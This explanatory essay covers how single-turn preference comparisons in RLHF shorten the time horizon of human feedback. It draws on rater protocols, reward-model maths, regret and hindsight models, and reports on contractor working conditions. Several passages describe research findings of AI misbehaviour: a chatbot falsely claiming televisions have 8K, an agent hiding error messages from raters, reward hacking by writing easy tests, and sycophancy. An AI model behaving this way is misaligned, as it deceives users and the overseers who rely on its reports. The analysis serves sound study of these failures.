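# How single-turn comparisons shorten the time horizon of human feedback

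## What is a single-turn comparison, and how does it train a model?

A single-turn comparison is a task in which a person, called a *rater*, reads two or more candidate answers to the same message and picks the best one. Raters are usually contractors. A *turn* is one message from the user and the model's answer to it. The comparison is "single-turn" because the rater chooses between versions of one answer and sees nothing that comes after it. Companies that build chatbots collect hundreds of thousands of these choices and train their models on them, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

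Raters compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why comparison data works so well. But the rater chooses before anyone has acted on either answer. If someone later loses their savings by following the preferred advice, the rater's choice stays in the dataset with no record of the loss. Whether this pushes chatbots towards answers that only make a good first impression depends on the details of the procedure, so it helps to trace how a single choice is used to train the model.

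### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant who is moving out next month fears that the landlord will keep the deposit, and asks a chatbot what to do. The model produces two answers. Answer A is one confident paragraph telling the tenant to skip the last month's rent and let the deposit cover it. Answer B asks which country the tenant lives in, and suggests photographing the flat and requesting an inspection in writing. A rater reads both and picks A. The dataset gains one record, called a *preference label*, which contains the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, but has no field for what happened to the deposit.

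The label goes to a second model, the *reward model*, which is typically a copy of the chatbot with a different final layer, so that it puts out a single number instead of words. Call that number $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

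$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Chess ratings follow the same curve. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the formula against choices by Anthropic's raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the responses, the raters preferred the higher-scoring one at very nearly the rates the formula gives.

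Training then consists of making the recorded choices look likely. For each label the reward model incurs a loss of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to shrink the total. If the tenant's answer A stands one point ahead of B, the loss is 0.31; if it stands one point behind, 1.31. Only the difference counts, and adding ten to every score would change nothing. A score is therefore not an amount of benefit to anybody. It summarises how often raters would pick this answer over others.

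Reinforcement learning comes last, and at this stage the raters have gone home. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters towards answers that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that later work copied, in building OpenAI's InstructGPT. They maximised, in its basic form,

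$$E\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_0$ is the same chatbot before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, and it limits how hard the chatbot can exploit errors in the reward model. Raters had ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes on a set of about 31,000 customer prompts that carried no human labels at all. This is how a modest number of judgements comes to steer everything a chatbot writes. If raters tend to pick the decisive answer about deposits, the reward model may well score decisive answers higher on visas and skin rashes too.

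Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit" environment, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one reward before the episode ends. Training, like the rater's judgment, therefore leaves out anything that happens after the answer.

Developers have since varied the last stage. For much of the work behind *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers had the chatbot write many answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the chatbot to imitate it. Direct preference optimisation, which *InstructionCP* (2024) credits to Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly, using a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. These variants change how a label affects the model, but they don't add any information to the label beyond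 what the rater knew.

### What the raters saw in three early projects

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write prompts and rate answers. Four-fifths of the reward model's training prompts came from customers, who had typed them into a test page for OpenAI's models, and the contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor read between four and nine candidate answers one at a time, gave each an overall score from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes such as "gives harmful advice". The contractor then ranked the whole set. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model was trained on these pairwise comparisons, excluding ties.

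These raters saw earlier turns of a conversation only when a customer had pasted them into the prompt, and such chats made up about 8% of the prompts. They saw nothing that came after the answer. They also weren't the users who had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could misread what the user wanted.

Early in the project, the team also asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped this question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and turned to more specific criteria, such as whether the answer contained sexual content or denigrated a protected group. Raters could check most of these by reading the answer, so they now mostly judged the text rather than its consequences. But the team kept the box for harmful advice. When two answers in the final evaluations were flawed in different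 ways, raters were also instructed to consider which was more likely to harm the end user, so a label could still reflect a rater's guess about consequences.

In Anthropic's protocol, raters wrote their own messages, asking for help with any task that text could handle. At every turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation then continued from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a parallel task, raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the *more* harmful answer each time. The interface recorded how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

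Here the rater wrote half the conversation and saw every earlier turn when choosing between answers. The rater saw some of what followed only after making each choice, and the conversation continued only from the chosen answer. Bai and colleagues describe no step at which a rater goes back to change an earlier choice. The screen had room for notes and a general rating of the conversation, as Lambert points out, but the reward model trained on the turn-by-turn choices.

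Raters could miss even problems they would have found by clicking a link. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and report that the raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

Meta's protocol for Llama 2 resembles Anthropic's on a much larger scale. The rater wrote a prompt, saw two answers from two different variants of the model, and had to choose one. The rater then graded the preference on four steps, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta's engineers put the grade to use by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss,

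$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

with a larger $m$ for a clearer preference, so that training pushed the scores of clearly unequal answers further apart. They gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, and the dialogues in them averaged 3.9 turns. In each comparison the two answers followed the same previous dialogue. As with the other protocols, the comparison ended with the answers themselves.

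Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, because a reward model loses accuracy once the chatbot's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. *Llama 2* stresses the need for new labels on the latest version of the chatbot before each round of training. If the tenant's deposit took three months to resolve, the outcome would have arrived about a dozen batches late and concerned a model that the team had long since replaced.

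### Long conversations, one answer at a time

Meta's raters compared individual answers, even though the conversations averaged 3.9 turns. Let $h_t$ be everything in a conversation up to and including the user's message at turn $t$. The label at that turn compares answer A following $h_t$ with answer B following $h_t$, and the loss is the one above with $h_t$ in place of $x$. At the first turn, $h_t$ is a single message. At the fifth, it holds five user messages and four answers. Later comparisons therefore include more history, but still nothing that happens after the answers being compared.

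According to Lambert, developers often collect a preference only on the last prompt of a conversation. When they collect one at every turn, they can split the conversation into separate training prompts, one per turn, each including the text that came before it. A ten-turn chat with ten choices then becomes ten single-turn comparisons, each with more preceding text than the last.

The preamble can contain news about how earlier advice turned out, but the credit or blame then goes to the wrong answer. Say the tenant writes at turn three that the landlord is now threatening to sue over the unpaid rent. A rater will then prefer whichever new answer deals better with the threat, while the label from turn one still favours the advice that caused the trouble. To correct that label, someone would have to compare the two first answers again in light of what followed, but the conversation never continued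 from the rejected answer, so it has no outcome to compare.

### Project Lily

The papers on these protocols are more than three years old, and Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, gives the most detailed recent view. It draws on leaked internal documents to describe how OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies.

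Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes the steps. The rater reads a prompt, sums up in one sentence what the user is trying to achieve, and then reads four answers from ChatGPT. The rater must point out at least three features that fit or violate the behaviour OpenAI wants, score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and write a justification. How OpenAI uses the scores in training is not public, but scores are easy to convert into comparisons. Lambert describes a common method, which pairs the top-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

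These contractors get a good deal more context than the InstructGPT raters did. Sometimes they see the whole exchange between the user and the chatbot. They can also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), this summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. This is a real improvement, because a rater who knows which country the tenant lives in can say whether withholding rent is legal there.

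All of this context, however, dates from before the answer. The raters do not see usernames, and no published account of the project describes them learning what a user did next. For most of the answers there is probably nothing to learn, since a user would normally have received one reply, not four. The criteria also focus on the text of the reply. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes raters judging whether a reply answers the question and has the right tone, and flagging factual errors only when these are obvious. Other teams may well check facts, and medical, legal and financial answers without sources do get extra attention.

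According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI wants its raters to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them. Several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to suicides. If those cases helped shape the raters' instructions, then harm that came to light over months led OpenAI to rewrite its guidelines, and raters now mark down flattery because of consequences they will never hear about individually. Guidelines can have this effect only for faults that someone has already noticed and that a rater can recognise on sight.

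### How much training still rests on human comparisons

Lambert, in a text updated for 2026, states that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and adds that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Human comparisons do now have two publicly documented substitutes.

One substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the responses instead of a human rater. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example from Anthropic, used a model's judgements for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now use no human data, and expects AI feedback to take over more of the work. The other substitute is an automatic check. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect answer as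 the rejected one, and a few lines of code can verify that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. No such program exists for the tenant's question. Human judgement will therefore probably be used longest for open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, although no company has published figures that would confirm this.

OpenAI has "thousands and thousands" of contractors helping to improve its models, as Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. A document behind that story indicates that some projects can involve more than 10,000 people, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Anthropic and Google also use human review. Human feedback is clearly still in use, but these numbers don't measure its share of training. Contractors also write prompts and devise hard problems,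 which Lambert names as the other main use of human data today. And some of the labels counted as human come from an AI, since contractors have been removed from these projects for letting one do the rating.

Whether a rater is a human or an AI may matter less than it seems for the time horizon of the feedback. When Meta's engineers tested GPT-4 as a judge of preferences, they asked it to choose the better of two answers. It was given the same prompt and answers as a human rater, and no more information about what either answer would lead to. Automatic checks are different, because a user with a mathematics problem mostly wants a correct answer, and a program can check correctness immediately.

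## What does it mean for feedback to have a time horizon?

The time horizon of feedback is how far ahead a rater looks when weighing a response's consequences. Suppose raters compare two responses to a tenant who wants a deposit back. A rater who picks the one that sounds better has a horizon of roughly zero, while a rater who considers whether the tenant will get the deposit back is looking months ahead. Both choices enter the dataset as the same kind of record.

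Critics of RLHF tend to assume that the horizon of feedback is short. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), for example, argues that because raters give feedback at the moment of the interaction, training favours surface features associated with immediate approval. Other researchers reply that a rater judging a single answer can already take much of the future into account. Writing down what a far-sighted rater would try to estimate helps show where the two sides disagree.

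### What an answer is worth to the user

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, divide events into two phases. The user talks to the chatbot until time $k$, then goes away and acts. The value of the conversation depends on the second phase:

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

$s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t is the user's action at that step, and $\theta$ is the user's preferences, which the chatbot doesn't know in advance. The reward $r$ measures how good the step is for a user with those preferences, and is different from the reward model's score. $N$ is the number of later steps that the sum covers. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each step is a month, a deposit returned three months after the conversation ends counts for $0.9^3$, or 73%, of what it would count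 at the end of the conversation. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the first step counts.

Suppose raters could watch the first $N$ steps before choosing. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison between two chatbots on that basis differs from the full comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards for a single step. With monthly steps, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible error is 18 when $N=0$. It falls to about 5 after a year of watching and 0.4 after three years. These are worst cases, and most advice stops mattering long before then. Liang and colleagues call standard RLHF "the degenerate case N=0".

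### Foresight and hindsight

A rater who sees none of those later steps has to guess at them. Liang and colleagues call the resulting estimate the *foresight value*:

$$\overrightarrow{V}=E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

The symbol $z$ is the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, which is mainly what they now believe but can include mood and attention. The function $b(\cdot\mid z)$ gives the probability they attach to each possible state of the world $s$, such as "this television has an 8K screen". $EU(s,z;\theta)$ is the average utility that would follow if the world were in state $s$ and the person acted on the beliefs in $z$. The foresight value averages this utility over everything the person thinks might be true.

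The *hindsight value* has almost the same formula:

$$\overleftarrow{V}=E_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\big[EU(s,z;\theta)\big]$$

The only change is that $s$ now comes from a world model $P^W$, in practice a language model that simulates what happens to the user. This model has information $z^W$, and developers can leave the chatbot's answer out of $z^W$.

The answer still affects the hindsight value because $z$ remains inside $EU$. For example, advice that persuades someone to buy a television changes what they do, but it can't change whether the television works as promised. In the foresight value, the answer influences both what the user does and how well the rater expects that to turn out, so a chatbot can raise its score just by raising the rater's expectations.

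The world model may be wrong about televisions. Liang and colleagues reply that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence them. That removes an incentive to mislead, although an inaccurate simulation will still produce some wrong labels.

The same distinction applies to ratings. A person gives an *immediate rating* before any downstream outcome is known, so it depends on their forecast. They give a *hindsight rating* after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

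### The television without 8K

In one *RLHS* case, a customer wants an 8K television, but none of the three the shop sells has 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did, while a version trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none did. Liang and colleagues scored such conversations by the customer's utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

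Here is how a rater might compare the two answers, with invented numbers. The honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, for a utility of 0. The false answer leads to a useless purchase, for a utility of −1. The rater hasn't seen the specifications and thinks there is an 80% chance that the false answer is true, in which case the customer would get the best possible deal. The rater's expected utility for the false answer is

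$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-1)=0.6$$

If these utilities serve as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater prefers the false answer with probability $\sigma(0.6)$, about 65%. Once the rater knows the outcome, the false answer has utility −1 and the probability drops to $\sigma(-1)$, about 27%. A reward model trained on many such labels would score the false answer 0.6 points above the honest one if raters gave the labels before they knew the outcome, and 1 point below it if they gave them after.

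This rater looked ahead to the purchase and allowed for the possibility that it would go badly. Their mistake was thinking the false answer was 80% likely to be true, and the chatbot can raise that estimate. If more confident wording raises it to 95%, the expected utility becomes 0.9 and the false answer wins 71% of the time, though the television is no better. The false answer wins more than half the time whenever the rater thinks it is probably true. More consistent raters would make things worse. If they responded five times as strongly to the same difference in expected utility, they would pick the false answer 95% of the time even at the original 80% estimate.

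So feedback can miss later consequences in two ways. A rater may not look ahead at all, or may look ahead and be wrong.

### Can one label already contain the future?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, question whether a label on a single answer must be a judgement about a single moment. Their argument depends on what raters have in mind when they choose.

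Most work on RLHF assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the sum of the rewards in each, which Knox and colleagues call the *partial return* model. In chatbot training, each stretch is usually one answer long, so the sum is just the immediate reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ then has no effect, and the labels carry no information about how much the future should count. Knox and colleagues point out that training in a bandit environment amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. They call this "an unexplained decision", since a conversation is a sequence and the rewards in a sequence are supposed to be summed.

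They then propose a different reading of the same labels. Let $h$ be the conversation so far and $y$ a candidate answer. Write $V^*(h)$ for the greatest total reward that anyone could expect from this point on, and $Q^*(h,y)$ for the total expected if the chatbot gives answer $y$ now and does everything right afterwards. The difference between them is the *optimal advantage* of the answer:

$$A^*(h,y)=Q^*(h,y)-V^*(h)$$

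The best available answer has an advantage of 0 and every worse answer has a negative one. *Regret* is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it measures how much an answer gives away compared with the best choice. In the regret model, the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(A^*(h,y_1)-A^*(h,y_2)\big)$$

Chess shows why this might matter. There is no reward until the game ends, so the partial return model scores a brilliant move and a blunder in the middle of a game the same. A good player can tell them apart by judging the position each move leads to.

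Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best possible handling of the tenant's dispute is worth 10. Asking which country the tenant lives in keeps that result possible, so its advantage is 0. Telling the tenant to stop paying rent limits the result to at most 4, however good the later advice is, so its advantage is −6. A rater who understands this will prefer the question, and the label will reflect months of consequences even though the rater saw only one turn.

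If raters judge this way, the reward model learns the advantage. A chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer is then doing what is best in the long run, because the rater has already taken the future into account. The awkward assumption about $\gamma$ is also no longer needed. The highest advantage in every situation is 0, so looking further ahead adds nothing to the score, whatever the discount factor. Developers could run the same training algorithm as before, and only the interpretation of the scores would change.

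### How well the regret model fits human choices

The main evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). Participants recruited online learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination was worth 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a little. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After dropping those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

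The regret model predicted these choices better than partial return did. It typically gave about a 57% probability to the choice the person made (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for partial return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). The improvement is modest, but a second result supports it. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward earned, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, so they were evidently thinking about what would happen after the clip ended.

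Unlike a chatbot's raters, though, these participants had played the game themselves, knew what each event was worth and could see the whole map. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, and that this will be less true where they lack expertise. A rater judging advice about tenancy law may not know which answer still allows the best result. Knox and colleagues ask, on a poster with the same title as the 2024 paper, whether raters might already be giving regret-based preferences without anyone noticing, but they leave the question open.

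According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers can derive the usual method of fine-tuning language models from either account of human preference. The success of today's chatbots therefore doesn't show which account is correct.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes the regret idea further by describing human judgement as "prospective" and "counterfactual". People imagine how a piece of reasoning will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. Two people who read the same text may prefer different lines of reasoning because one expects the first to succeed and the other expects it to fail.

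Kim and colleagues also change the definition of regret. Knox and colleagues assume that the best possible behaviour follows the action being judged. Kim and colleagues instead assume that the model that wrote the text continues it, and they define regret as the gap between the best achievable result and the result that model would achieve. Their training method, RePO, therefore adds a term for the rest of the text to the loss used in direct preference optimisation.

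In tests with a small Qwen model, RePO won 36.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after an adjustment for answer length, against 23.9% for direct preference optimisation. It also did better on most of the mathematics benchmarks, though KTO, another existing method, beat it on a few tests. But the preference data were synthetic, and the labels for the mathematics problems came from checking which solutions were correct. The results show that the method trains good models, but they are little evidence of how human raters think. The future in question also extends only to the end of a piece of reasoning, whereas the tenant's problem begins after the answer is complete.

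### What the rater expects to happen next

A clarifying question is only useful if the chatbot uses the reply sensibly. A rater judging the question therefore has to predict what the chatbot will do, and may well be wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by replacing perfect future behaviour in the model of feedback with the behaviour the rater expects.

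Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can take a fast road along a cliff or a slower road inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver. If a rater wrongly assumes the car will drive flawlessly, their labels will train a clumsy car to take the cliff road. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that a mistake of size $\delta$ about the value of one action can reduce the trained system's long-run reward by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is ten times the original mistake. In their simulations on a small grid, accurate beliefs generally gave better results, although a slightly unreliable agent did best when the simulated rater assumed it was perfect.

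They also tested whether people's expectations affect their choices. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster and one more cautious drive, all of them legal. After quality checks, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car behave well ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers given with very high confidence. Still, everyone's clips came from the same set, so the difference probably came from what people expected the car to do next.

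The time horizon of a label depends on the rater's forecast as well as on the format of the task. Raters can think ahead during a single-turn comparison, but they get no help doing so, and the comparison records their conclusion whether or not their forecast was accurate.

### A reason to rely on forecasts

Some safety researchers see a danger in lengthening the horizon by showing raters what happened afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI agents to maximise only the reward for their next action, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. That reward includes a human or AI overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

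Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge each action without seeing what it led to. The aim is to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that its designers would reject if they understood it. For example, an agent rewarded for eventual results might write very easy tests for a program at step one so that its code passes them at step two. An overseer whose approval depends on observed outcomes can end up rewarding the same kind of plan.

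This conflicts with the argument for hindsight less than it seems to. The false claim about the television is a single bad answer that looks good, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix that kind of problem. They add that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to convince the rater that its action will turn out well. They also don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. Their argument matters more for agents that take many actions and could interfere with the evidence of how things turned out. For a chatbot giving advice, poor forecasts by raters are the more pressing problem.

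### When raters see only part of what matters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens to training when raters miss something important. In their model, a sequence of events $s$ has a true total value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only some evidence $o$, such as a log file. The rater then considers every sequence that could have produced this evidence and averages their values:

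$$\hat G(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

where $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives to $s$ after seeing $o$. The rater prefers whichever evidence has the higher average. Ordinary RLHF takes no account of the gap between $\hat G$ and $G$, so it trains the system to produce events that look good to the rater.

Lang and colleagues prove that this leads the trained system to show at least one of two faults when the same events always produce the same evidence and the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes the rater overestimate its results by more than the best system would. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating its results.

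In one example, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log shows nothing about a package, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or the agent never tried it. In a simulation where the rater thought these equally likely, the agent learned to hide the errors. Overjustification is more like a student using an entire weekly meeting to prove how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

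The same reasoning applies to time if what the rater can't see is everything that happens after the answer. Liang and colleagues make this connection, arguing that RLHF can go wrong whenever raters are uncertain about the present or the future. In the television example, the false answer seems worth 0.6 but is really worth −1, so the rater overestimates it by 1.6. The corresponding overjustification might be a chatbot that pads good advice with reassurance and references until the useful part is hard to find.

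Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly about the world, would give correct feedback on average even without observing anything. For example, a rater who knew that a chatbot says "yes, it has 8K" about every television would ignore the claim. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is hard to imagine a rater knowing a new model that well.

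Developers could instead try to correct for what raters don't see. This helped in three of the four simulated cases that Lang and colleagues tested, but the correction requires knowing what raters believe, and even that is sometimes not enough. If two outcomes always leave the same evidence, developers can learn only an average of their values from such labels, however many they collect.

### Four possible causes

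If raters' forecasts are poor or missing, the single-turn format is only one possible reason. Four features of the job could be responsible, and each would affect the television example differently:

- Raters judge one answer at a time. They don't see the customer ask "are you sure?" on the next turn, or the chatbot withdraw its claim.
- They may have little time. Looking up the specifications could bring the 80% down to nearly zero, but only for a rater with a few minutes to spare.
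- Their pay may discourage checking. Under a piece rate, meaning pay per finished task, those few minutes cost the rater money even if nobody has set a deadline.
- They get no follow-up. Nobody tells them that the television was useless, so the label stays as it is, and they don't learn to be more suspicious of the next confident claim.

These causes overlap in practice, since a low piece rate also creates time pressure, but they call for different remedies. More time and better pay can help only when a rater could find the relevant facts by looking for them. No rater can look up whether a particular landlord will return a deposit three months from now. Someone has to wait and find out, or simulate the result.

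## How much time and money does each judgement get?

A rater might need a few minutes to look up a television's specifications, and that time is either unpaid or paid for by an employer. Published times for a single task range from under a minute to half an hour, and the top rates recruiters advertise range from 7.50 to 400 dollars an hour. Researchers recorded the shortest times themselves. Companies rarely publish their time limits, so most of the evidence about commercial work comes from raters who spoke to journalists, many anonymously.

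### Times that researchers measured

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional raters as they made 4,200 choices. For each choice, the rater read a conversation of three to five turns from Anthropic's public preference data, then two candidate answers, and picked one or declared a tie. The median time was 48 seconds when raters judged which answer was less harmful and 47 seconds when they judged which was more helpful. The averages were 56 and 57 seconds, respectively.

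These figures leave out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which excludes breaks but may also exclude time a rater spent thinking or searching the web in another window. The raters worked on their own laptops and could stop after any batch of ten, so they probably weren't rushing to meet a strict deadline. Afterwards they watched a replay of each session and explained their choices aloud, which took about five times as long as choosing. Explaining a decision takes longer than making it, so this doesn't show that the original choices were careless.

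In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that their raters took 419 seconds to make a plain choice between two answers, almost nine times the *PERSONAJUDGE* median. The tasks were much harder. A language model had written deliberately demanding questions about a source document, such as a request to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. The raters had to think about what a good answer would contain, skim the document and read two long answers carefully. In the full version of the task, highlighting passages they liked or disliked and ticking reasons added only 36 seconds, so most of the seven minutes evidently went on reading and comparing.

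CH-Wang and colleagues' raters highlighted about 415 words per answer on average. Highlights could overlap, so this doesn't measure answer length, but each answer was probably several hundred words long. At an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, a rater could read 200 words in 48 seconds and about 1,750 in 419 seconds. The difference between the studies may therefore have little to do with how careful the raters were. The time per comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how long and difficult the text was.

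### Time limits in commercial work

In 2023, some raters working on Bard, the Google chatbot that came before Gemini, had three minutes to check an answer. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, found this limit in documents that workers shared with Bloomberg, and also interviewed six of the workers. The instructions told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One worked example treated the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film as a minor error. Another dealt with evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

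Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

Later time limits for rating Gemini were longer, but at least one of them was then cut. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, for a Guardian investigation, and they described tighter and tighter deadlines. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the investigation in full. One worker, who stayed anonymous, had 30 minutes per task when she started in early 2024. About six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. Another worker, Rachael Sawyer, had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes.

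A rater can also feel hurried without a timer. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another GlobalLogic rater who spoke on the record, was first told not to worry about time because quality came before quantity. Her managers soon asked why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later, by her account, a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done".

Google also made some of the work harder to do quickly. In December 2024 it stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise, according to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater told Bansal that he had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, which he knew nothing about. He would have to look everything up, while a specialist might spot a mistake at a glance.

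Some judgements get a second look. One GlobalLogic worker said that after she submitted her answers, other raters received the same cases, and the raters met to settle disagreements. In her experience, though, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer.

"Victoria", an anonymous communications specialist, described the most severe time limit in recent reporting to the Turkish news site Bianet. She worked through a broker on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Victoria had been billing twenty hours a week, but billed three hours in her last two weeks, and she wasn't paid for the time she spent refreshing the page for new tasks. Bianet doesn't specify whether she was comparing answers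 or doing other training work.

Her story fits a wider pattern. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on these platforms, and almost all of them described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The article summarises a November 2026 essay in Rest of World by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, who cites Dzieza's interviews. The interviews are better evidence of a trend than one person's account, although people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

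Not every rater describes being rushed. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, told Nieman Lab that her work for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, mostly came in 30-minute blocks. She read real, anonymised chat histories and rated the model's responses against a list of criteria. She called the income "incredibly helpful".

Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the GlobalLogic raters were testing Gemini rather than training it, and their timers are only indirect evidence of how companies collect preference labels. But Google's statement doesn't rule out indirect effects. Even training labels usually affect a chatbot only through the reward model, and a test result can affect which version of a chatbot a company releases. In 2023 Google had told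 Bloomberg that ratings don't directly affect its models' output, but also that it used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models".

### What the limits leave for checking

Suppose a rater has to compare two 500-word answers. At the assumed 250 words a minute, reading both once takes four minutes. The table shows how much time is left under each reported limit and what the task costs in wages. The wages are based on the starting rates that workers gave for the same projects, which were 14 dollars an hour for Bard and 16 or 21 for Gemini, depending on the rater's grade.

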